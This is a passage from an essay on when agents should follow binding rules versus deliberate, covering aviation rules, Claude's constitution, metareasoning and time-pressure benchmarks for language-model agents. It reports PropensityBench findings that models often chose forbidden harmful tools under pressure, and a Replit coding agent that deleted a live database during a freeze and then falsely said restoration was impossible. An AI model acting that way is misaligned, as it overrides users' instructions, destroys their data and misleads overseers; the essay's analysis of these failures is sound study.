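The engineers still used judgement when they decided how many needless alerts to accept to avoid one collision, and they adjusted the design over six rounds of tests. A 2025 European Union regulation lets large aircraft carry ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in place of the current TCAS. But collision avoidance is a narrow problem that a handful of numbers can describe. Few of the situations a language-model agent meets are that simple, so Pollack and Ringuette's doubt about settling every decision in advance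 still applies to such agents.

### The rule that pilots ignore

A crew should have the aircraft at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land by a set height. If they don't, the approach is unstable, and airline policy is to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The trigger is measurable, and pilots practise the manoeuvre.

About 4% of landing approaches are unstable, and flight crews go around (abandon the landing) in only about 3% of those, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). The Foundation's briefing to regulators, *Go Around Decision Making & Execution Project* (2017), describes the failure to go around as intentional non-compliance, so forgetfulness is not the main explanation.

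A pilot who continues an unstable approach can see the runway and has probably landed safely from one before. Going around takes time and fuel, and each safe landing from an unstable approach makes the limits seem more overcautious. Nothing in the cockpit forces the pilot to comply, so crews treat the mandatory go-around policy as a suggestion and weigh it against finishing the flight.

The crews may be partly right. If the limits catch many approaches that carry little extra risk, the airline has chosen a poor trigger, and enforcing it strictly would cause thousands of unnecessary go-arounds. But the crews' record of safe landings can't show whether the limits are too strict, because accidents are so rare that a pilot could take a serious extra risk for years without having one. An airline could narrow the limits to cover only dangerous approaches and then enforce them. If it leaves the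 current limits unenforced, pilots learn that they may overrule a written limit whenever the outcome looks fine.

| Rule | Trigger | Fixed response | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Passing the calculated speed | Take off | Whether the aircraft can fly at all |
| TCAS | A spoken advisory | Climb, descend or hold the rate as told | For American crews, whether complying would endanger the flight or the other aircraft is safely in sight |
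| ACAS X | The cheapest action in the table | The advisory, or none yet | The costs and the model, which engineers set beforehand |
| Go-around | Outside the limits at a set height | Climb away and try again | On paper very little, in practice almost everything |

### When a response should bind

A binding rule needs a trigger that someone can measure without first settling the difficult question. A crew can read their speed from an instrument. The police in Uvalde had no instrument that showed whether the attack was still going on. The exception to V1 has the same weakness, since the crew must judge whether the aircraft is "unsafe to fly".

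The time available also affects how useful a binding rule is. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds from the advisory to the collision, too little to find out whether the controller or TCAS had better information. A pilot on an unstable approach often has longer and can watch the runway throughout, so the rule helps less and is harder to justify to the pilot who has to follow it.

Designers are justified in removing the check only if they have tested the response in advance. Engineers calculate stopping distances and test them in aircraft, and they ran ACAS X against more than 100,000 recorded encounters. Binding people to a response is dangerous when nobody has tested it in the circumstances they face, as it was for the crew who used an in-flight hydraulic checklist while taxiing.

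Quick responses also suit a binding rule best when following the rule needlessly does little harm compared with wrongly departing from it. A crew that takes off with a burst tyre will usually land safely, while one that stops too late may leave the runway at high speed. A needless climb uses some fuel and causes some disruption. The captain of the Vincennes had announced that he would engage the aircraft at 20 miles. That trigger was easy to measure and he had very little time, but the response was irreversible, and a rule binding him to it would have made him shoot down the airliner sooner.

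Finally, other people may be relying on the response. Überlingen is the clearest case, because a manoeuvre that was safe by itself became deadly when the other crew did as instructed. Someone acting alone can depart from a rule and bear the result, but in a coordinated system, a departure that makes sense for one participant may endanger others who are counting on that participant to follow the rule.

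Few rules meet all of these conditions equally well. If a rule clearly fails one, the designer should first try to repair it, for example with a better trigger. If that doesn't work, the designer should leave the rule as a habit that people can set aside.

### Fixed limits and judgement in Claude

AI developers have to decide how much of a model's behaviour to fix in advance. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and act. The constitution relies mainly on Claude's judgement, but Fortune (2026) reports that it also contains hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack.

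In its announcement, Anthropic grants that specific rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable. It objects that people can't foresee every situation, so a rule may work badly in a new one or do harm when the model follows it too rigidly. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom we trust to use their judgement rather than a rigid checklist.

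The research on fire commanders supports only part of that comparison, because their quick judgement depended on having fought many similar fires. A model may have read about thousands of emergencies without ever acting in one and seeing the result, so its skill in a particular kind of emergency needs testing before anyone trusts it as they would a veteran's.

*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Zvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it puts safety and the hard constraints ahead of Claude's own ethics mainly because it worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail. On this reasoning, a fixed limit is most valuable when a model's judgement has gone wrong, which is also when the model would be most likely to argue its way round a flexible limit.

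A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* on LessWrong gives another argument for fixed limits. If a model that is free to use its judgement deceives its developers, it can offer a complicated justification that some staff may accept. The company may then not agree that anything has gone wrong. If the model had crossed a clear line, everyone would find the violation easier to recognise and act on.

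Anthropic explains its reasons for the constraints because it wants Claude to understand them and ideally agree. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* objects that this looks like an invitation to debate the limits. The objection has some force, because a precommitted policy should hold even when the agent finds a good argument against it. But an explanation can help a model recognise an unfamiliar case that the rule should cover. Explaining a limit is compatible with precommitment if the model may question the limit in conversation but must still obey it.

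Training alone can't guarantee that obedience. The legal scholar Yuval Shany complains in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution contains little about how Anthropic uses it in training. Even a firmly worded constraint remains a habit unless separate software enforces it.

The bioweapons limit is also easier to obey than the rules for pilots, because Claude can comply by refusing, however little time it has and without coordinating with anyone. A pilot who does nothing after V1 or a TCAS advisory may crash. The case for absolute prohibitions therefore doesn't carry over directly to absolute instructions to act.

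### Rules under pressure

An agent may follow a rule in a calm test and break it when a task is going badly. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests this by giving language models simulated tools and observing which ones they use. Each scenario offers a safe tool for the task and a harmful one that the instructions forbid. The safe tool keeps failing, while the model receives messages about deadlines, scarce resources or the urgency of the mission to put it under pressure. The researchers generated the scenarios with a language model and used automatic checks to confirm that each could be solved.

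The models chose the forbidden tool in about 19% of scenarios on average without pressure and about 47% under pressure. OpenAI's o3 chose it least often under pressure, in 10.5% of scenarios, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79%.

These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current agents. The differences between models are more informative, because they suggest that language models don't inevitably break rules under pressure. The averages also combine several kinds of pressure, so they don't show the effect of a deadline alone. The deadlines were statements in the text, so an agent that broke a rule after reading that time was short had not necessarily run out of time to think.

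In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. There was no emergency, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and the restoration worked.

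When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and panicked. That is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible story about its own behaviour without access to what produced it. The record of what the agent did is more useful. Nothing obliged it to act quickly, and it could have asked if it was in doubt.

The freeze met most of the conditions for a binding rule. Software can detect an attempt to change a database, waiting would have done Lemkin very little harm, and he was relying on the agent to leave the data alone. But the rule existed only as an instruction, and the agent still had the permissions needed to break it. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and live databases, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change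 their code.

The company with the payment servers could do the same by withholding permission to delete customer data while leaving the agent free to diagnose the failures and restore the old software. But if a repair ever did require a deletion at night, the agent would have to wake someone up, and payments would keep failing until that person answered.

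## Calculating whether a pause is worth its cost

The agent managing the payment servers is free to choose whether to diagnose the failures or roll back to the old software first. Whether it should diagnose first depends on how likely the rollback is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong rollback would do, and how many payments would fail during the diagnosis. A designer can combine these in a short calculation.

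Let p be the chance that the stored response is right, and L the extra loss if it is wrong. Let q be the chance that thinking catches the mistake, c the cost of delay per minute, and t the minutes of thought. The agent should think when

q(1 − p)L > ct

A pause is worthwhile when the expected gain from thinking, (1 − p)qL, exceeds the loss from waiting. Here 1 − p is the probability that the stored response is wrong, q is the probability that thinking catches the mistake, and L is the loss avoided by catching it. The agent incurs the loss from waiting whether or not it finds a mistake.

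Suppose a rollback is right 80% of the time. When it is wrong, it causes 3,000 extra failed payments, perhaps because the old software clashes with a database that the update has changed. Suppose also that five minutes of diagnosis always catches the mistake, so q is 1. The expected gain from diagnosis is 0.2 × 3,000, or 600 fewer failed payments. At 20 failures a minute, the delay adds 100 failed payments, so the agent should diagnose first. At 200 failures a minute, it adds 1,000, so the agent should restore the old version at once. The break-even point is 120 failures a minute.

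The quick test is an informal version of this sum, except that none of its questions asks whether thinking would help.

### Thinking that makes the answer worse

So far, thinking can only correct mistakes. In practice an agent can also reason its way out of a good answer. If thinking overturns a right response with probability r, at a loss of M, the rule becomes

q(1 − p)L − rpM > ct

Suppose thinking leads the agent to reject a correct rollback one time in ten, and that leaving the faulty software in place would also lose 3,000 payments. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.8 × 3,000, or 240 payments. The expected gain from thinking falls from 600 payments to 360, and the break-even point falls from 120 failures a minute to 72. At 100 failures a minute, the agent should now act immediately, whereas the earlier calculation favored thinking.

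With these numbers, if the rollback is right more than about 91% of the time, thinking does more harm than good even when the delay itself does no harm. At 95%, thinking would save 150 payments on average by catching bad rollbacks and lose 285 by cancelling good ones. So it can make sense to bind an agent to a response even without time pressure, because its second thoughts may be less reliable than its first.

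### Stopping partway

The agent can also pause for less than five minutes. It often catches the most mistakes early in a diagnosis, so suppose that it catches half of the remaining mistakes each minute, ignoring wrong reversals for now.

| Minute of diagnosis | Mistakes caught so far | Payments this minute saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 300 |
| 2 | 75% | 150 |
| 3 | 88% | 75 |
| 4 | 94% | 38 |
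| 5 | 97% | 19 |

At 20 failures a minute, the agent should stop thinking after four minutes, because a fifth minute would save 19 payments while 20 more failed. At 200 a minute, it should think for one minute and then act. The earlier calculation ruled out a five-minute pause at that rate, but not a shorter one.

Stopping early is useful only if the agent has an answer when it stops. An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready and improves it with more time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of game-playing programs that search a little deeper on each pass. Such a chess program looks one move ahead, then two, then three, and plays the best move it has found when its time runs out. The payment agent could work the same way by starting with the rollback as its answer and replacing it only if the evidence counts against rolling back.

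Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of such choices around 1990. They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in what the agent then does, minus the harm done by the delay. In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of their book, Liu (1999) gives two reasons not to compute. The delay may do more harm than the computation does good, or the result may not change what the agent does. If the company is going to restore the old version whatever the logs contain, reading them first has no value. The q in the sum should therefore be the chance that thinking catches the mistake and changes the action.

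### A program that timed its own diagnosis

Horvitz and Rutledge applied this reasoning to medical emergencies in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (1991). Their program, Protos, estimated the probability that a patient had a particular condition and determined when to stop calculating and recommend a treatment.

A dangerous treatment is worth giving only if the condition is likely enough, so each decision had a threshold probability. Protos calculated upper and lower limits for the true probability, which moved closer together as it worked. If both limits lay on the same side of the threshold, further calculation couldn't change the decision, so the program stopped. Otherwise, it estimated how much calculating a little longer would improve the decision and subtracted the harm the delay would cause. If the result was zero or less, it acted, using the midpoint between the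 limits as the probability.

The program also needed a figure for the harm from delay. To get one, the researchers would ask someone to imagine having the illness and being treated after a certain delay, then ask what risk of instant, painless death they would accept in exchange for a complete cure. If the person would accept a higher risk when treatment came later, the difference measured the harm from the extra delay. The researchers expressed this harm in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

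In one case, a patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause was either heart failure, which calls for removing fluid, or low blood volume, which calls for adding fluid. Either treatment could kill a patient who needed the other. Protos calculated for 115 seconds and recommended treating heart failure. The researchers then lowered the patient's blood pressure further, which made the benefit of the right treatment fall eight times as fast, and Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds.

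| Case | Cost of delay | Seconds before acting | Why the program stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure or low blood volume | Lower | 115 | Further calculation couldn't change the decision |
| Heart failure or low blood volume | Higher | 30 | Further calculation wasn't worth the delay |
| Severe or minor breathing problem | Lower | 40 | Further calculation couldn't change the decision |
| Severe or minor breathing problem | Higher | 20 | Further calculation wasn't worth the delay |

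The shorter calculation led to the same decision as the longer one in both cases. Horvitz and Rutledge report that it was often best to act after a small fraction of the full analysis. But the researchers had set up these simplified problems in advance, and Rutledge himself supplied the emergency-medicine expertise. The results show that the method can work, but they don't show how often it would lead to good decisions in a hospital.

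Protos usually looked only one step ahead, which sometimes caused errors. It could rate the next step worthwhile several times in a row while the expected result for the patient kept getting worse. It could also stop too soon. Suppose the payment agent needs two minutes to compare the updated servers with the others, and the first minute yields no useful information. A rule that considers only the next minute will never start the comparison. The researchers therefore had the program look two or more steps ahead, which takes more calculation.

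Counterintuitively, making delay more harmful sometimes led Protos to deliberate for longer. As a treatment loses value with delay, the probability needed to justify it rises. If the program's limits happen to move with that threshold, the decision stays open.

### The inputs that are hardest to know

The agent can estimate the harm from delay by counting failed payments, but a designer who enters an average failure rate will miss two problems. First, the rate may rise. If 20 payments fail in the first minute and the number doubles every minute after that, a five-minute pause loses 620 payments instead of 100, and thinking could save only 600. Second, the harm may jump suddenly. If the installation program will change the database in three minutes, and a rollback becomes unsafe after that, the fourth minute of delay does far more harm than the first three together.

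Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Action*, suggest a way to simplify this calculation for emergencies such as trauma care. The designer asks experts how much worse each important outcome becomes with delay, instead of modelling how every part of the situation might develop. For the payment servers, an engineer could say what a rollback would be worth now, in three minutes and in ten. This is less work, but it relies on the engineer having seen enough failures to estimate these values.

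The loss from a mistake, L, may depend on the loss from delay. Suppose a wrong rollback does no damage except to waste time while the real fault continues. The expected loss from acting at once and the loss from pausing then both grow in proportion to the failure rate, so the rate cancels out of the comparison. With p at 0.8, five minutes of diagnosis is worthwhile if a wrong rollback would waste more than 25 minutes, whether 20 payments are failing each minute or 200. A high failure rate is a reason to skip the diagnosis only if L doesn't rise with it.

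Small errors in p matter most when confidence is high, because the gain depends on the chance of being wrong. An agent that is 98% sure when it should be 96% sure underestimates the value of thinking by half. The company's records may show how often rollbacks fixed past failures, but that average could be a poor guide to an unusual failure. A single misreading can also distort several inputs at once. The crew of the Vincennes were too sure that the aircraft was a fighter, which would also have made any check look unlikely to change their minds, so a calculation based on their beliefs would have supported firing.

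The hardest inputs to estimate are q and r, because they describe the results of thinking that the agent hasn't done yet. The agent's own impression of how useful its reasoning will be is weak evidence. A designer can get better estimates by giving the agent past incidents with known causes and counting how often five minutes of diagnosis leads it to decide against a bad rollback, and how often against a good one.

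Rough figures are still enough for some decisions. At 20 failures a minute, with the one-in-ten error included, thinking is worthwhile for any p below about 88%, so a designer who is confident that p lies between 70% and 85% doesn't need a more precise estimate. At 70 failures a minute, thinking is worthwhile for some values in that range but not others, so the calculation doesn't settle whether to pause. Horvitz and Rutledge found similar sensitivity in Protos, where small changes in the harm from delay sometimes changed the recommended treatment.

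### The time it takes to decide

Working out whether to think also takes time. If payments are failing at 200 a minute and the agent needs a minute to estimate the inputs, it loses 200 payments before concluding that it should have acted immediately. It could first consider whether the estimate is worth making, but that takes time too, and so on without end.

*Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning* (Greenwald and Zilberstein, 2003) describes a common design in which a higher-level reasoner, treated as perfectly rational, controls the computations below it. This design ignores the computation that the higher level itself uses. The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed the problem in 1967 using an agent that has to bet on which of two pairs of five-digit binary numbers has the larger product. The agent can multiply the numbers or guess. Hacking accepted that the choice between multiplying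 and guessing might itself need controlling, but he implied that each higher level takes less work, until the agent can safely ignore it.

Tash (1994) argues in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* that weighing the effort of a multiplication against the risk of a bad guess seems more complicated than either multiplying or guessing, and that choosing the best way to do the weighing is harder still. Tash concludes that someone outside the agent has to decide what it may ignore. Russell and Subramanian likewise argue that choosing the ideal amount of thought for every decision is seldom useful, because that choice is often harder than the decision itself. They propose looking for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, which they call bounded optimality. The designer then judges the program over all the situations it will meet, and the agent only has to run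 it.

This moves the work to the designer. Tash points out that finding the best program for speed chess could be as intractable as finding the best moves. But a designer has weeks, and can settle for a rule that is merely good. The payment agent could follow one rule: if fewer than 72 payments a minute are failing, diagnose for up to five minutes, and otherwise roll back. Applying it takes one comparison. The designers of ACAS X likewise had a computer fill in the table before takeoff. However, the estimates behind the number 72 are now fixed too, and the agent will keep using them after they become wrong.

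Sometimes even a simple rule for deciding when to think isn't worth having. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* calls the potential improvement from reasoning about when to plan the "metareasoning gap", and found that its techniques did best where the gap was large. In the first version of the payment calculation, thinking for five minutes gains 500 payments overall at the low failure rate and loses 400 at the high one. If the two rates are equally common, an agent that always thinks gains an average of 50 payments per incident. An agent that could instantly make the right choice about whether to think would gain 250. If choosing takes a minute, the average falls to 140, still better than always thinking. If it takes two minutes, the average falls to 30, and the agent would do better to always think.

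### How often to re-check a plan

An agent carrying out a plan must repeatedly decide whether to think further, because the plan may have gone out of date since it last checked. In *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, O'Ceallaigh and Ruml ask when an agent that can stay where it is should do so to think further, and how many steps of an unfinished plan it should commit to before checking again. They found that considering both questions carefully let agents reach their goals sooner in several standard test problems.

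A simple model shows how the interval between checks should depend on the rate of change. Suppose each check costs the payment agent the equivalent of 10 failed payments in lost time. Once every 100 minutes on average, something happens that spoils the plan, and it costs 20 payments a minute until the next check. If the agent checks every T minutes, a problem goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so the total cost per minute is

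10/T + 0.1T

This is lowest when T is 10 minutes. Checking every 5 or 20 minutes makes it 25% higher. If problems become four times as common, the best interval falls to 5 minutes, so the agent should check only twice as often.

Checking at fixed intervals still wastes effort when nothing has happened and is slow when something has. A filter override responds to events instead, and can make an agent consider an option that conflicts with its plan. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pair it with a compatibility filter, which passes new options on for deliberation if they fit the agent's existing plans. The agent drops conflicting options unless they meet one of the override's conditions.

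The compatibility filter may be crude. For example, it could reject any option that overlaps in time with something the agent already intends to do. Such a filter will sometimes let through an option that conflicts with the plan or block one that doesn't.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option leads it to reconsider its plan, and bold when it sticks to the plan anyway. They illustrate both with a repair robot that plans to fix a computer display by replacing the picture tube and brings a new tube along.

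| What the robot finds | What it does | Does that pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves an expensive tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, repair is only slightly better and deciding took too long |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
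| There is a spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would hold up important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, the robot fits the worse tube but is still right not to compare the tubes first, because the benefit of the better one would not have made up for the delay.

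If the designer makes the robot reconsider less often, it will waste less time but miss more good alternatives. The best setting of the override depends on the stakes. The robot might sensibly reconsider whenever it has a chance of saving an expensive tube, but ignore small differences between tubes. Bratman and colleagues also suggest that an agent could adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

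### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

It takes experiments to find out whether boldness helps more often than caution, and Pollack and Ringuette built Tileworld to study such questions. In this simulated grid, an agent moves tiles into holes and avoids obstacles, all of which appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter controls.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation to compare bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time re-examining plans that were still good. But when the world changed fast, the cautious agents tended to do better, because the bold ones kept pursuing goals that had disappeared.

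Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld. The agent now had to refuel, could carry several tiles at once, and scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole, so it had more to think about. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each combination 51 times. The least committed agent interrupted its work to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan.

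The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change, though not by a huge margin. Its advantage was small in a slow world, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank. At the slowest and fastest rates, the difference could have been due to chance. Pollack explains the growth by saying that unnecessary thought does more harm as the world speeds up. In a slow world, the agent has time to consider the few new options that appear. In a faster one, more options appear and there is less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But opportunities also become more valuable as the agent completes fewer of its tasks, and a committed agent misses some good ones. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly every task.

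Kinny and Georgeff found that cautious agents did better in fast-changing worlds, but Pollack found that they never clearly did better. Differences between the agents could explain this. Kinny and Georgeff used a modified form of the filter, while Pollack stayed closer to the original. Even the most committed agent in Pollack's tests could occasionally abandon a plan. An agent that is bold by default but reacts to a few important events may avoid most of the losses of a purely bold one.

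Neither experiment gives a rate of change at which a real agent should switch from boldness to caution. The switching point depends on how fast the world changes compared with how fast the agent thinks, and on how much time or computation each reconsideration takes. Tileworld is also deliberately artificial, and in both studies the experimenters set the degree of commitment rather than having the agents learn it.

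### Training a model to choose when to plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained a language model to decide for itself when to plan. Much as in the payment calculation, they weigh the expected improvement of a new plan over the existing one against the text the model must produce, the time that takes, and the instability caused by changing plans too often.

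The researchers first tested Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, without further training. It played Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. They told it never to plan, to plan at fixed intervals, or to plan before every action, and ran each version 100 times.

| When the model planned | Average score | Average tokens produced |
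|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every step used more than three times as much text as planning every four steps, and erased most of the benefit. Delay can't explain this, because the game waits while the model writes. The researchers suggest that the model kept changing its plan. In a second task, finding a route through a partly hidden network, the model that planned at every step doubled back most often. Models that never planned also doubled back a lot, so having a plan helped as long as the model stuck to it for a while. In the payment sum, r stands for this harm from planning too often.

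The best planning interval varied between models. A smaller Llama model got sharply worse at Crafter the more it planned. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network task with little or no planning, perhaps because the task was easy for it. A designer therefore can't assume that planning every four steps will suit one model because it suited another.

Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan always or never, so the researchers instead trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps. It then practised by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, and came to plan less often and more briefly. Its final score was 0.387, compared with 0.298 for a model trained in the same two stages without plans.

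The first stage was essential. A model that skipped it and went straight to reinforcement learning scored 0.210 when it was allowed to plan and 0.274 when it wasn't. Penalties also needed care, because in early attempts, penalising frequent planning and other faults often led models to stop planning altogether.

The trained model also slightly outscored an untrained model almost nine times its size, while producing 85% less text. But the trained model had practised the game, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better timing. The researchers didn't train a model to plan at fixed intervals, so the results show that learning to plan beats learning without plans, but not how much choosing when to plan helped. The researchers also used another language model to rate whether each new plan was justified, either because the old one was complete or because something unexpected had happened.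 The share rated as justified rose from 35% after the first stage of training to 41% after the second, so most new plans were still unjustified by this measure.

In a live service, each of those unnecessary plans would also have taken time. The researchers include delay in their formula but set it to zero because neither game moved while the model was planning. Their model therefore had no chance to learn to account for delay, the drawback of planning that matters most for the payment agent. Agents trained under time limits do have to learn this.

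## Measuring how language-model agents perform against the clock

To measure how delay affects an agent, researchers need a task that keeps changing while the agent reasons. Wen and colleagues built three, which they call the Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start whenever a car hits it. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears. In Overcooked, it makes soup alongside a partner that follows its own script.

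Each game advances one step after the agent has had time to produce a set number of tokens, from 32,000 at the slowest setting to 4,000 at the fastest. If the agent has no action ready by then, the game applies its default action. The researchers can also make a game harder without changing the clock, for example by adding obstacles to Snake. They scale each game's results from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result any agent achieved in that game.

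The researchers compared two kinds of agent built from DeepSeek's models. The fast agent chose one action per step using V3, which answers without long reasoning. The planner used R1, which reasons at length, to write out a series of moves before making any of them.

With a time limit of 8,000 tokens per step, the fast agent's score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. It answered in time but didn't plan far ahead. In one Snake game, it moved toward the nearest food and trapped itself within three steps. The planner identified the trap but was still reasoning when the snake had to move.

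The planner instead struggled under time pressure, and its score on games of medium difficulty fell from 0.92 at the slowest setting to 0.05 at the fastest. The table gives averages over the three games, and its last column shows a combined agent called AgileThinker.

| Tokens per step | Fast agent | Planner | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
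| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The fast agent's answers always fit within 4,000 tokens, so a slower clock did not change its score. Most of the drop in the planner's score came between 16,000 and 8,000 tokens, probably because many of its plans took more than 8,000 tokens to write.

The planner performed poorly as a fast agent when the researchers cut its reasoning short. When they stopped R1 at 4,000 tokens and made it answer, it averaged 0.01, mostly because it had not yet chosen a move.

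R1 did better in Freeway when it wrote a program to choose its moves. Writing such a program lets an agent prepare its own stored responses during a task. In Freeway, a short program can search every route through the traffic, and the program-writing agent scored 0.70 at 8,000 tokens a step, well ahead of both the fast agent and the planner. The advantage did not extend to the other games. One Snake program looked only five moves ahead, and one Overcooked program left the cook standing with an onion because all the pots were full.

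### A planner and a fast responder in parallel

AgileThinker runs both models at once. The planner reasons without interruption about the game as it was when the planner started. Towards the end of each step, the fast model reads the current state and whatever the planner has written so far, then chooses an action. This lets it use the planner's unfinished reasoning and allow for what has changed since. In the Snake game with the trap, the fast model used the planner's warning and headed for safer food.

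AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games got harder, a much smaller drop than the fast agent's. It fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as time pressure increased.

The designer has to decide how many tokens of each step to reserve for the fast model. The fast model could not use the planner's advice when it had only 500 tokens, but when it had too many, it started so early that it missed what the planner wrote later in the step. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

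Running two models together also uses more computing power, which might explain the improvement. The researchers tested this by making the models take turns, so that their combined output was no longer than a single agent's. AgileThinker did somewhat worse in Freeway and Overcooked under this limit but still beat both single agents in all three games.

AgileThinker did not beat the simpler agents in every setting, although Wen and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms them. In Snake, the planner scored 0.96 to AgileThinker's 0.83 at the slowest setting, and the fast agent scored 0.48 to AgileThinker's 0.42 at the fastest. On hard games with a newer DeepSeek model, the fast agent was also slightly ahead on average at the fastest setting. Combining the two approaches seems most useful at intermediate speeds, when there is time for some planning but not enough to finish before the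 situation changes.

The team also ran the games in real time, and AgileThinker again came first in all three. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so a step of 8,000 tokens lasted about six minutes. Even the 4,000-token setting would allow more than three minutes per step, far longer than the crews over Überlingen had.

### Training in a world that does not wait

AgileThinker's models were not trained against a clock, and its designer fixes how they divide the time. Schneider and colleagues instead trained a single model to divide the time itself. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, and two games, Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. Their method changes ordinary reinforcement learning in three ways.

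The first approach is to train the model in the real-time loop. If it reasons for too long and a car hits the frog, it loses the reward, so training discourages long reasoning when it is dangerous.

The second deals with stale information. Agents normally receive a new state only after they act, so an agent that reasons through three updates of the game chooses its move using a view of the road that is three updates old. Schneider and colleagues inserted each new state into the model's reasoning text as soon as the game produced it, so the model could revise its answer before giving it if a car had moved.

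The third change is to shorten the interval between updates gradually. Training began with 1,600 tokens between updates, and the researchers cut that number by about a fifth after every 40 of the 640 training steps, reaching 50 by the end. The model learned to play well while it had plenty of time and then adapted to having less.

They added these changes one at a time and measured the share of the available reward each version earned on the Snake tasks it had practised.

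| Training | 200 tokens per update | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the agent | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New states added during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Clock tightened gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Practising in a moving game made the largest difference at the fastest setting. Fresh observations helped most at 200 tokens, perhaps because an agent has less time to use new information at the faster settings. The gradual clock helped most at those faster settings, but the researchers always added the changes in the same order, so the table doesn't show how well it would work without the fresh observations. On a Snake task the model had not practised, the last two changes together added only 8 points at 50 tokens.

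### Counting the two kinds of error

The researchers then counted how agents failed at an unfamiliar Frogger task, which required crossing the road and returning to the starting square. They ran 256 layouts eight times each. At the highest time pressure, the game moved every 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words of reasoning.

| Agent | Real-time errors | Logic errors | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without a clock | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
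| Limited to a fixed budget | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the new method | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

Some zeros in this table reflect the test conditions more than the agents' skill. The agent trained without a clock made no logic errors at 50 tokens, but every episode ended while it was still thinking, so it had little chance to make one. Its result at the slowest setting, 400 tokens, is better evidence of its reasoning, because it won 49.2% of episodes and still made no logic errors. The budget-limited agent had to act before every update, so it could not make a real-time error.

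A fixed budget can work well. At 400 tokens, the budget-limited agent won 97.2% of episodes, slightly more than the 94.6% won by the agent trained with the new method, but at 200 tokens it won only 27.8%. Designers who cap an agent's reasoning therefore need to test it near the cap, because a budget that is ample for one task may fail badly on a slightly faster one.

The agent trained with the new method won far more often at the highest pressure because it kept both kinds of error fairly low. This suggests that it learned to act sooner when waiting was dangerous, but the counts only record how each episode ended, not how long the agent thought at each point.

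The evidence comes from one small model in two simple games with few possible moves. Schneider and colleagues measured time only in tokens. Their gradual clock works only if the trainer can slow down the environment, so a developer could use it in a simulator but not on a real road. A company could slow down a simulated copy of its payment servers, but the agent would learn only from the failures the engineers had thought to simulate.

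### Conflicting results for AgileThinker

When Schneider and colleagues tested AgileThinker on unfamiliar tasks, it earned an average of 18% of the reward across all speeds, no better than the agent trained without a clock. Its reward also fell by more than half as the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50. The researchers attribute this poor performance to the fixed division between thinking and acting and to the lack of any practice in real time.

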